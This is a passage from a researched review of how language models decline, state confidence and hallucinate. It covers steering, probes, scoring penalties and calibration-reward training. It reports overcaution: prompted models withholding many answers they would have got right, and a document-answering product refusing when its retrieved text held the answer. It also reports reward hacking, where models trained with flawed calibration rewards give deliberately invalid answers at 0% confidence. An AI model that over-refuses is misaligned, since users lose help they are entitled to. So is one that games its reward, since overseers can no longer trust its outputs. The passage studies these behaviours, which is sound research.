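| 4 | Decline if its confidence is below a stated threshold | Whether it follows the threshold |

The researchers ran phases 1, 2 and 4 on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. Steering requires access to a model's activations, and they did it only on Gemma. They left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it declined only 4% of questions in phase 2. The results therefore come from models that were already fairly willing to decline.

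For GPT-4o, they compared confidence with other possible reasons for declining. They measured a question's difficulty by how often GPT-4o got it right over 20 runs with the options shuffled. A retrieval score measured how closely Wikipedia text matched the question, as a stand-in for how easy the fact is to find. They also included measures of the question's topic and wording. All of these went into a logistic regression:

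$$P(\text{decline}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_D D + \beta_R R + \cdots$$

where $C$ is confidence, $D$ difficulty and $R$ the retrieval score. To compare the effects fairly, the researchers put every measure on a common scale. The standardised effect of confidence was 0.99, about ten times that of any other measure. An effect of that size means that when confidence falls by one standard deviation, the odds of declining rise by a factor of $e^{0.99}$, or about 2.7.

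Even so, confidence left a lot unexplained. On a scale where 0 means no better than predicting the same rate of declining for every question, confidence alone scored 0.106, difficulty 0.019 and the retrieval score 0.005. The paper estimates that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%. The coefficients of the paper's simplest regression imply about 56%, so the estimate depends heavily on which other measures the regression includes.

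These results for GPT-4o are correlations, but phase 3 provides causal evidence. Kumaran and colleagues took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its best answer to declining, and 25 on which the preference was weak. They used only questions Gemma had answered correctly, so that the groups would not differ in accuracy. They subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first to get a "high confidence" pattern, which they then added or subtracted while Gemma processed new questions. Gemma declined about 28% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. The steering was at most 6% of the size of the activations, far weaker than the steering Ferrando and colleagues used.

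It is less clear that the pattern represents confidence. The researchers built it from the gap between Gemma's best answer and option 5, so it probably also includes a general tendency to choose or avoid option 5. They attributed 67% of the effect to probability moving from option 5 to the real answers. But Gemma chose whichever option had the highest probability, so this is nearly the same as saying that it declined less often. Phase 2 avoids this problem because the researchers measured confidence before they introduced option 5. The two phases together make a good case that confidence affects declining, but neither does so alone.

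The signal also predicted poorly which answers were right. As steering raised the share of questions Gemma answered from 33.5% to 93%, its accuracy on them fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. It must have got about half of the additional questions right, twice as many as it would have by guessing. When steered furthest toward low confidence, Gemma was therefore declining nearly as many questions it could answer as questions it couldn't. A probe on its activations just before the answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59.

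Kumaran and colleagues also asked each model to rate its confidence in its phase 1 answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did. But in all four models, adding the ratings to the token probabilities gave better predictions of which questions the model would decline. A model's reported confidence can therefore be related to its behaviour, even when the report is not very accurate.

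In phase 4, GPT-4o's decisions depended more on its own confidence than on the stated threshold, and it was very cautious. At 80% confidence, it was as likely to decline as to answer when the threshold was only about 46%. Gemma, by contrast, declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80% when given the prompt that worked for the other models. The researchers tried 20 rewordings of the prompt and used the one that produced the most abstention at the top threshold.

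### Recognising an unfamiliar name and guessing anyway

An uncertain speaker can sensibly give a more general answer instead of declining. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people in conversation expect each other to be as informative as the situation requires (the maxim of quantity) and to assert only what they have grounds for (the maxim of quality). A more general answer can satisfy both maxims when the speaker lacks a detail. For example, someone who doesn't know which part of Australia the cyclist Allan Peiper comes from can still say that he was born in Australia.

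*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) tested whether models do this. The researchers used the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters, because these were trained on a public collection of text that could be searched for names. They took sentences such as "Allan Peiper was born in" and replaced the real names with invented ones of a similar kind. In the samples they checked, a typical real name appeared about 100 to 2,000 times, depending on the type of fact, and a typical invented name appeared at most twice.

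A probe on the activations at the end of a name could distinguish real names from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.90 in models with more than 2 billion parameters. A second probe, on the activations just before the completion, could predict whether the model was about to write something specific or general. But the models overwhelmingly wrote specific completions for both kinds of name, even though an invented person has no real birthplace to report.

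The models might have started on a specific answer by chance and then had to finish it. To rule this out, Srinivas and colleagues compared the probabilities of correct general endings and wrong specific ones. The specific endings were still more probable in the larger models, while the general ones were more probable in the smallest. Adding background about the person raised the probability of specific endings relative to general ones.

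That comparison is less informative than it looks, because the general endings included "his hometown" and "his birthplace". "Allan Peiper was born in his birthplace" is true but uninformative, so it violates Grice's maxim of quantity. People rarely write such sentences, and a model trained to predict what people write should give them a low probability however uncertain the model is. A fairer test would offer an ending such as "Australia", which is general but still useful.

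### Whether the two results conflict

Kumaran and colleagues found that models act on their confidence, while Srinivas and colleagues found that models fail to act on a signal that a name is unfamiliar. These findings are compatible, mainly because the models were trained differently. The Pythia models had learned only to continue text, and a sentence that begins "Allan Peiper was born in" usually ends with a place. The four models in the abstention study also had chat training. Claude's two replies about Michael Batkin show how much this can matter, since the same model guessed in one format and declined in the other.

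The two studies also tested different actions. GPT-4o and Gemma only had to choose option 5, and the prompt encouraged this by advising that "It's better to be safe than sorry". To retreat to a general claim, a model has to work out which parts of an answer it can support and write a sentence containing only those, so a model could be good at declining and bad at retreating. Neither study tested whether a chat model retreats when allowed to. A direct test would offer a specific answer, a correct general one and the option to decline, and check whether the model moves from the specific answer to the general one as its confidence falls.

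In its reply about Josh Batson, Claude declined to name a paper but correctly added that he "may be a researcher or author".

### Familiarity and truth

The probes and features for unfamiliar names are accurate, but a model can also be wrong about a familiar name. It may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" because it knows nothing about her. It may complete the same sentence about Barack Obama with "Chicago" because his name and the city's often appear together. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether probes can detect both kinds of error.

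To sort errors into these two kinds, they stopped the model from using the subject's name when it produced the answer and measured how much its predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they attributed the error to a learned association with the subject. The table shows how well various signals separated each kind of error from correct answers in Llama 3 8B.

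| AUROC | Errors with little link to the subject | Errors from a learned association |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia page views for the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

Page views detected the first kind of error nearly as well as the probes did, even though they contain no information about the model's computation. Much of what the probes detect may therefore be how well known the subject is. Cheang and colleagues selected errors of the second kind because they rely on the subject as heavily as right answers do, which must account for some of the drop. But a signal that tracked whether an answer was true should still have separated these errors from right answers.

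They then trained Llama to decline, using 1,000 errors of one kind and 1,000 correct answers it was supposed to keep giving. After training on errors with little link to the subject, it declined 82% of new questions that had produced such errors. It declined questions that had produced association errors about as often as those it had previously answered correctly (28% and 29.5%). Training on association errors raised the refusal rate for questions that produced them to only 33%.

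Association errors were rare for obscure subjects and more common for popular ones. Among the most-viewed subjects, 52% of Llama's answers were right, 14% were association errors and 34% were other errors. So nearly three in ten of its mistakes about well-known subjects were the kind its internal signals detect poorly. Claude recognised Karpathy's name and knew his field, so its error about him was probably an association error too.

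## Why test scoring rewards guessing, and scoring that penalises errors

Chat training can teach a model to decline questions about names it doesn't recognise, yet chatbots still guess at facts they don't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons that apply whatever happens inside a particular model. Learning to imitate text produces some false statements even if every sentence in that text is true, and the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing over answering "I don't know". Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* and adds an experiment on four leading models.

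### Errors from training on true text

Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation starts with a *base model*, which has learned to continue text but has had no chat training. Such a model spreads its probability over many plausible statements. Producing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true ones from false ones, because anyone can turn the model into a true-or-false classifier. Let $V$ be the valid statements and $E$ the plausible errors. The classifier sees a mixture, half of it drawn from the training text and half drawn evenly from $E$. It accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that

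$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\mathrm{err}$ is the chance that the model produces an error and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{class}}$ is the share of the mixture that the classifier gets wrong. The last term, $\delta$, compares the total probability of all the accepted statements under the model with their total probability in real text.

The factor of 2 comes from counting the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above $1/|E|$, but the statement makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the mixture. Accepting it therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's. Now suppose the classifier rejects true statements that make up 30% of real text, which is 15% of the mixture. If $\delta$ is small, the model also puts about 30% of its probability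 on rejected statements. At most $|V|$ of these are true, and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so true statements account for very little of the 30% and errors for nearly all of it.

Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text and, for now, that the model cannot answer "I don't know". The model can do no better than give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half of the mixture wrong. The bound is then $2 \times 0.5 - 1/364$, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

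Kalai and colleagues call a small $\delta$ a weak form of calibration, meaning that the model produces a certain set of statements about as often as people write them. $\delta$ doesn't measure the confidence a chatbot states. Training on text should keep $\delta$ small, because a model that gave this set too much total probability could improve its predictions by scaling that probability down. A chatbot that declines every question about an obscure birthday has a large $\delta$, since people do write such birthdays down, but its stated confidence could still be perfectly calibrated.

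Adding "I don't know" to the training text wouldn't solve the problem, because a base model learns to write the phrase about as often as people do in similar passages, even if it lacks a fact they had. For example, people who write obituaries know the dates they include, so the model learns to state a date there even when it lacks the correct one.

### Facts that appear only once

To estimate how many such gaps a model has, Kalai and colleagues use a method devised by Alan Turing. It uses the share of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays ten times, eight times for Einstein and once each for two other people. Those two single mentions are 20% of the total, so about 20% of the birthday mentions in further text should be for people whose birthdays weren't in the training text. A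 base model will still give dates for these people, and nearly all of the dates will be wrong.

According to the paper's summary, if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of them wrong. The full theorem subtracts several corrections from this minimum, including $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ training examples. With $\delta = 0$ and the same 20% of facts appearing once, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million.

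Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had proved an earlier version of the theorem that left out questions and abstention. *Innovation* (2026) points out an oddity in that version, which defines a fact as anything contained in the source of the training text. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating whenever it wrote a true sentence that Wikipedia lacks. The newer theorem avoids this by sorting statements into valid ones and errors from the start.

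The result about rare facts explains only part of what people call hallucination. Books and articles tend to appear in many places, so the one-off rate for references should be low, yet chatbots are notorious for inventing them. DeepSeek-V3 also counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", although spelling follows a regular pattern. Its tokens for the word are D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide most of the letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and got it right. Kalai and colleagues attribute both failures to poor models, which is plausible.

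### How accuracy scoring rewards a guess

Later training could remove many of these errors and does remove some, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way models are scored limits how many. If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know" whenever $p$ is above zero.

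In the revised paper, Kalai and colleagues show the effect on two OpenAI models with SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when instructed to always guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 21.8% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.2% |

Accuracy ranks o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini ranked first. The instruction to guess made it answer about 62 more questions in every 100, but it got only about 6 more right. It had been declining questions on which its guesses were right less than 10% of the time, which is what a user would want it to do.

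To find out how common this scoring is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten tests in June 2025. They took them from four leaderboards: HELM Capabilities, the Open LLM Leaderboard, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know":

- multiple-choice or exact-answer questions: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH and MuSR
- competition mathematics: Omni-MATH and the hardest level of MATH
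- following instructions: IFEval
- repairing software: SWE-bench
- expert-level questions: Humanity's Last Exam

The tenth, WildBench, uses an AI grader with a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a "fair" reply that contains factual errors gets 5 or 6, so a bluff can still score higher than "I don't know". AI graders also sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

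Ten tests is a small sample. HELM as a whole contains hundreds, and some reward caution, such as BBQ, a test of social bias in which "I don't know" is the right answer to many questions. But developers quote the ten in their announcements, so the review covers the scores that matter commercially.

The evidence that test scoring causes models to guess is weaker. Kalai and colleagues show that an incentive to guess exists, but they don't measure how much of current models' guessing comes from it. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the questions even though OpenAI faced the same leaderboards as other developers, so a developer can evidently resist the incentive.

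### Deriving the penalty rule

The remedy is to take points away for errors. Wang and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer, $-k$ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. An answer with probability $p$ of being right scores $p - k(1-p)$ on average, so answering does at least as well as abstaining only when $p \geq k/(k+1)$.

With $k = 4$, the confidence threshold is 80%. If a model is 70% confident, its expected score for answering is $0.7 - 4 \times 0.3 = -0.5$ points, so it should abstain. Under plain accuracy scoring, the same guess would have an expected score of 0.7.

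Researchers write this rule in different ways. With the threshold written as $\tau = k/(k+1)$, dividing every score by $k+1$ gives $1-\tau$ for a right answer, $-\tau$ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Answering then earns $p(1-\tau) - (1-p)\tau = p - \tau$ on average, so the choice is unchanged. Adding $\tau$ to all three scores gives another version, in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention $\tau$.

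| Scoring | Right | Wrong | Abstain | Average for answering at $p = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Penalty, $k = 4$ | 1 | −4 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Rescaled, $\tau = 0.8$ | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Reward for abstaining | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The last three always recommend the same action at a given threshold, but they aren't interchangeable in an average over several thresholds. A difference of 0.006 points at a threshold of 90% becomes 0.06 on the scale with a nine-point penalty, so the choice of scale can decide which model looks better overall. (The 2025 paper also has a misprint that would mislead anyone who copied it. It pairs a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2, when the penalty should be 3.)

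Exams have used such penalties for decades. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the rule in the question, which they call an "open rubric", because the harm from an error varies too much for a model to guess. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. They also want the leading tests to change, since another specialised hallucination test would have little influence compared with the tests used in leaderboards.

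### Four leading models under the rule

Kalai and colleagues tested whether their scoring would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one; otherwise, it abstains. The table shows scores without and then with this safeguard.

| | Accuracy, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
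|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who cares about accuracy would leave it out. With a penalty of 1 for errors, the safeguard raises every model's score, whether or not the question states the rule. Because the penalty alone makes the safeguard worth adopting, the experiment gives stronger support for penalising errors than for announcing the penalty. Announcing the rule also helped, since all four models scored higher under the penalty when the question stated it.

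Kalai and colleagues also report that the safeguard helps when the stated penalty is zero, but in that condition they replaced the safeguard with a procedure in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains. The gains were only 0.01 or 0.02.

At the higher penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by answering nothing.

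### Whether models follow a threshold in the prompt

Those four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. The small open models in Moon's experiments mostly didn't, and a line offering "I abstain" as a reply affected whether they abstained far more than the threshold did. Without that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made them abstain less, by 5.5 percentage points. On up to 40% of the questions, depending on the model, they abstained at one threshold but answered at a higher one, which no fixed estimate of their chance of being right could justify.

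The wording of the instruction affected how often the models abstained more than the numerical threshold did. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions with the wording of Kalai and colleagues, and on 24% when Moon expressed the same rule as a three-point penalty. When they were given no threshold and simply asked to say "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, they abstained on 55%. Moon also cites *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling and colleagues, 2026), which found that adding an "Unknown" option to true-or-false questions inflated abstention.

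Moon tested whether models ignore a threshold because they have no usable estimate of their own chances of being right. The prompt showed each model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that the answer was right, gave the threshold, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. At a stated probability of 70%, the model should answer under a threshold of 50% and abstain under one of 90%. The 12 models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. This may be partly because some models gave their own opinion of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability. When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, the average rose to 0.18.

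Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded much better to a supplied probability. But when they had to judge real questions themselves, with the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about 3 percentage points.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, found that it matters which payoff changes. Their prompt announces points for each outcome, asks the model for its confidence, and adds principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. After each abstention they asked for a best guess, so they could see whether the model had been right to decline. If a right answer earns $\alpha$, an error costs $\beta$ and an abstention earns $\gamma$, answering pays when

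$$p \geq \frac{\beta + \gamma}{\alpha + \beta}$$

The experiments usually gave 1 point for a right answer, deducted 1 for an error and gave 0.4 for abstaining, so a model should answer only when it is more than 70% confident. One test raised the penalty for an error to 100, which moves the threshold to 99.4%. GPT-5 mini still withheld only 47% of the answers it would have got wrong, compared with 48% before. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 instead increased this share to 78%. Abstaining then scores more than a certain right answer, yet the model still gave 68% of the answers it had right. It responded to the larger reward without working out that it should always abstain.

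Software can apply the threshold if the model doesn't. Moon converted each model's P(True) into a corrected probability and released an answer only if that cleared the threshold. This let through 46% of answers at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%, whereas models with the "I abstain" line answered 7% to 9% at every threshold. The software scored clearly better at 50%, but at 75% the difference was too small to be sure of. Its score also depended on having suitable calibration questions. When a correction fitted to trivia was applied to PopQA, which has many questions about little-known subjects, the software scored worse at 75% than never answering.

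### Training on the rule

Moon also trained OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, to answer only when its corrected P(True) was above the stated threshold. The training examples used thresholds of 50% and 90%. After training, the model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold and none at the 90% threshold, but only 17% at the 30% threshold, where it should have answered the most. A second version, trained on four thresholds, answered fewer questions as the threshold rose: 64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%.

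Neither version had learned to apply the rule reliably. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, both answered about 93% of questions at a threshold of 75%. Users often make such requests, which have no bearing on the rule.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared training a model to abstain with training a separate "selector" to judge its answers. They trained Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning under the $(1-\tau, -\tau, 0)$ rule at thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%. One version of the training always penalised errors as if the threshold were 75%, whatever the prompt stated. The selector was a copy of the same model trained on 8,000 graded answers. They tested every method at thresholds of 65% and 85%, on 2,000 trivia questions and on 500 questions from a different set, NQ-Open.

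| | Trivia: answered | Trivia: wrong among answers | Trivia: score | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, threshold in prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Reinforcement learning, cost follows threshold | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | −0.023 |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed cost | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.027 | −0.077 |
| Corrected P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | −0.012 |

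Reinforcement learning made the model more careful but hardly taught it to use the threshold. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of trivia questions answered by about 2 percentage points, whether the penalty for errors had varied with the threshold in training or stayed fixed. Results varied a lot between training runs, so the comparison between the varying and fixed penalties is inconclusive.

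Terven and colleagues suggest that the arithmetic may be the cause. The training compares each sampled response with the others to the same question. A right answer scores $1-\tau$ and a wrong one $-\tau$, where $\tau$ is the threshold. The difference is always 1, so the threshold cancels out if all eight samples are answers. The model can learn how heavily errors are penalised only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions.

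The selector did best on both sets, and its three training runs took under 2 hours in total, compared with nearly 24 hours for the 12 runs of reinforcement learning. But on NQ-Open, no method scored better than never answering. Strict marking was part of the reason. In a hand-checked sample of 150 responses, the software had marked 40 correct ones wrong. With those corrections, the selector still scored −0.004 on NQ-Open.

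Training may work better with a single fixed penalty for wrong answers. Moon cites a study by Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) in which one model trained on many penalties responded weakly to differences between them, while models each trained on one penalty did better than an external threshold when the penalty was high. An operator who knows how serious errors are in one application could choose a penalty to match, but a general chatbot serves users with very different needs.

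### The cost of abstaining too often

Under the rule with $k = 4$, a model that abstains when it is 90% sure gives up an expected $0.9 - 0.4 = 0.5$ points, the same amount it would lose by answering when 70% sure. A prompt can easily make a model too cautious by accident. When Zong and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, it answered only 29% of PopQA questions. It withheld 88% of its errors, but also 53% of the answers it would have got right. Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions. Their full prompt also asked for a confidence figure, and removing that request reduced the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered from 56% to 25%.

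A refusal that looks cautious can also hide a fault elsewhere in the system. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) applied the four-point penalty to products that answer from a customer's documents, without telling the products about it. The authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the products. In pilot runs, a third of that product's failures were refusals even though the documents it had retrieved contained the answer.

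Scoring every abstention as zero also assumes that the user loses nothing by getting no answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained leaves out useful ones such as "I would guess 1964", and that few users will state a confidence threshold. A model could do well on their tests by guessing or abstaining as the stated threshold requires, yet still choose poorly between the two when a user asks a question without stating one.

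### Whether hallucination is unavoidable

Some researchers argue that no change of scoring can remove hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) offers proofs that every computable model must hallucinate. One proof lists all the models and all the possible inputs, then defines a "truth" that differs from the first model's output on the first input, from the second model's on the second, and so on, so every model is wrong on at least one input. Another uses the halting problem. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, so a model that answers every such question with yes or no must make infinitely many errors.

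The "truth" in the first proof is built to defeat the models on the list, so it gives no reason to expect errors about anything people actually ask. (A further theorem, that each model fails on infinitely many inputs, has a faulty proof. It chooses which model to contradict with the formula $k \bmod (k+1)$, which always equals $k$, so it contradicts each model only once. Listing every model infinitely often would repair it.)

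The proofs also leave no room for abstention. The first would count "I don't know" as a wrong output, and the second allows only yes or no. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the 2025 paper, points out that models can abstain when uncertain. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that can't hallucinate because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". A program could similarly avoid wrong answers to the halting problem by running the other program for an hour, then answering "yes" if it has stopped and "I don't know" if it hasn't.

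OpenAI is right that hallucination isn't inevitable, but only because a model could avoid it by never answering. How many questions a useful model would have to decline to keep its errors rare matters more, and the theorems on either side don't give a number. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that there is a trade-off. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones.

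OpenAI's reply also depends on the words "when uncertain". A database can report that it has no entry for a query, but a language model has no such list of what it knows. It has to rely on internal signals, and Cheang and colleagues found that these signals are poor at detecting errors that come from learned associations. A model that is 95% sure of a popular misconception is above an 80% threshold, so it will follow the rule correctly by answering, and lose 4 points.

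## Training a model to state its confidence

Terven and colleagues tried to train a model to abstain when its confidence was below a stated threshold. The model became more careful but did not learn to use the threshold. Another approach is to reward the model for stating its chance of being right and let the user or other software decide what to do with the number. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, answers it, writes a short analysis of what might be wrong, and ends with a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1.

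### The reward

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. RLCR subtracts the squared gap between confidence and correctness:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 50%, they earn 0.75 and −0.25.

If an answer has a true chance $p$ of being right, its expected reward is

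$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The final term is zero when $q = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its average reward is then $p^2$. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If the model states its true chance, an answer with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.36, and one with a 30% chance gets 0.09. Claiming certainty about the 60% answer would reduce its average reward to 0.20.

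The reward must include the point for a correct answer. Without it, the best expected reward is $-p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is right. This is zero whether the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong, so a model could get a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues rewarded a model for calibration alone, its accuracy fell to zero while its Brier score was perfect.

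### Why a logarithmic penalty can fail

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, so it might seem a good substitute for the squared gap. A right answer would then earn $1 + \ln q$ and a wrong one $\ln(1-q)$. With honest confidence, the expected reward is

$$p + p \ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

An answer with a 50% chance of being correct has an expected reward of $0.5 - 0.69$, or about −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a reward of 0, so the model would do better by giving one. The same is true whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct.

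The problem arises because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. As $p$ rises, the expected reward changes at a rate of $1 - \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which is negative for small $p$ because the logarithm grows without bound. A bigger reward for being right shrinks the problem but can't remove it. If a right answer earned 10 points, a deliberately wrong answer would score better only when the best answer had less than about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being right, which would rarely matter. The squared gap never exceeds 1, so a one-point reward for a right answer is enough to prevent the problem.

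Damani and colleagues tested this with a game in which a model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time. The model trained with the squared gap predicted 34.4% of draws correctly, with a calibration error of 0.02. But the prompt had told both models they could give the invalid answer with 0% confidence, which made that strategy easy to find. On ordinary questions, where the prompt didn't suggest it, the model trained with the logarithmic penalty never learned the strategy and did only slightly worse than RLCR.

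### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. Damani and colleagues removed both necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and one from another third. The model wrote 32 responses to each question, and training adjusted it towards those with a higher reward than the average for that question.

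They compared RLCR with a model that they rewarded only for correct answers and then asked for its confidence. They also trained a classifier of the same size to judge that model's answers. The table gives results on HotpotQA with both necessary paragraphs present, and averages over six question sets not used in training.

| | HotpotQA: right | AUROC | ECE | Six other sets: right | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
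| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for being right | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| The same, using token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration on HotpotQA while reducing accuracy by less than one point. But the ordinary model's token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than RLCR did, so temperature scaling could probably have achieved much of the same improvement in calibration. On the unfamiliar datasets, RLCR was also clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which rescaling can't improve.

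The results were less impressive in mathematics, where Damani and colleagues trained on 15,000 problems. RLCR and the classifier both had a calibration error of 0.10, but the classifier had a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). RLCR caught up when the model first learned from 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. But this version got only 43.8% right on unfamiliar subjects, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. It often found the right answer while reasoning and then put an arbitrary number in the answer field. Adding a one-line instruction not to do this raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

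MIT's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* reports that RLCR reduced calibration error by up to 90%. That is true of HotpotQA, but the average reduction on the six unfamiliar datasets was about 54%, and the remaining error of 0.21 is large. The model still showed the hard-easy effect after training, with an error of 0.30 on CommonsenseQA, where it got 91% right, and 0.34 on SimpleQA, where it got 12% right. If it was underconfident throughout the easy set and overconfident throughout the hard one, its average confidence was about 61% on CommonsenseQA and 46% on SimpleQA.

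The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Without the analysis, RLCR's calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the ordinary model to write the same kind of analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

RLCR teaches a model to report uncertainty rather than to abstain. When Damani and colleagues asked an ordinary model and an RLCR model who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, both gave a wrong name, the ordinary model with 100% confidence and the RLCR model with 25%. Software can use stated confidence to choose among several sampled answers. Weighting each answer's vote by its confidence gave higher accuracy than a simple majority vote.

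### How ordinary post-training damages calibration

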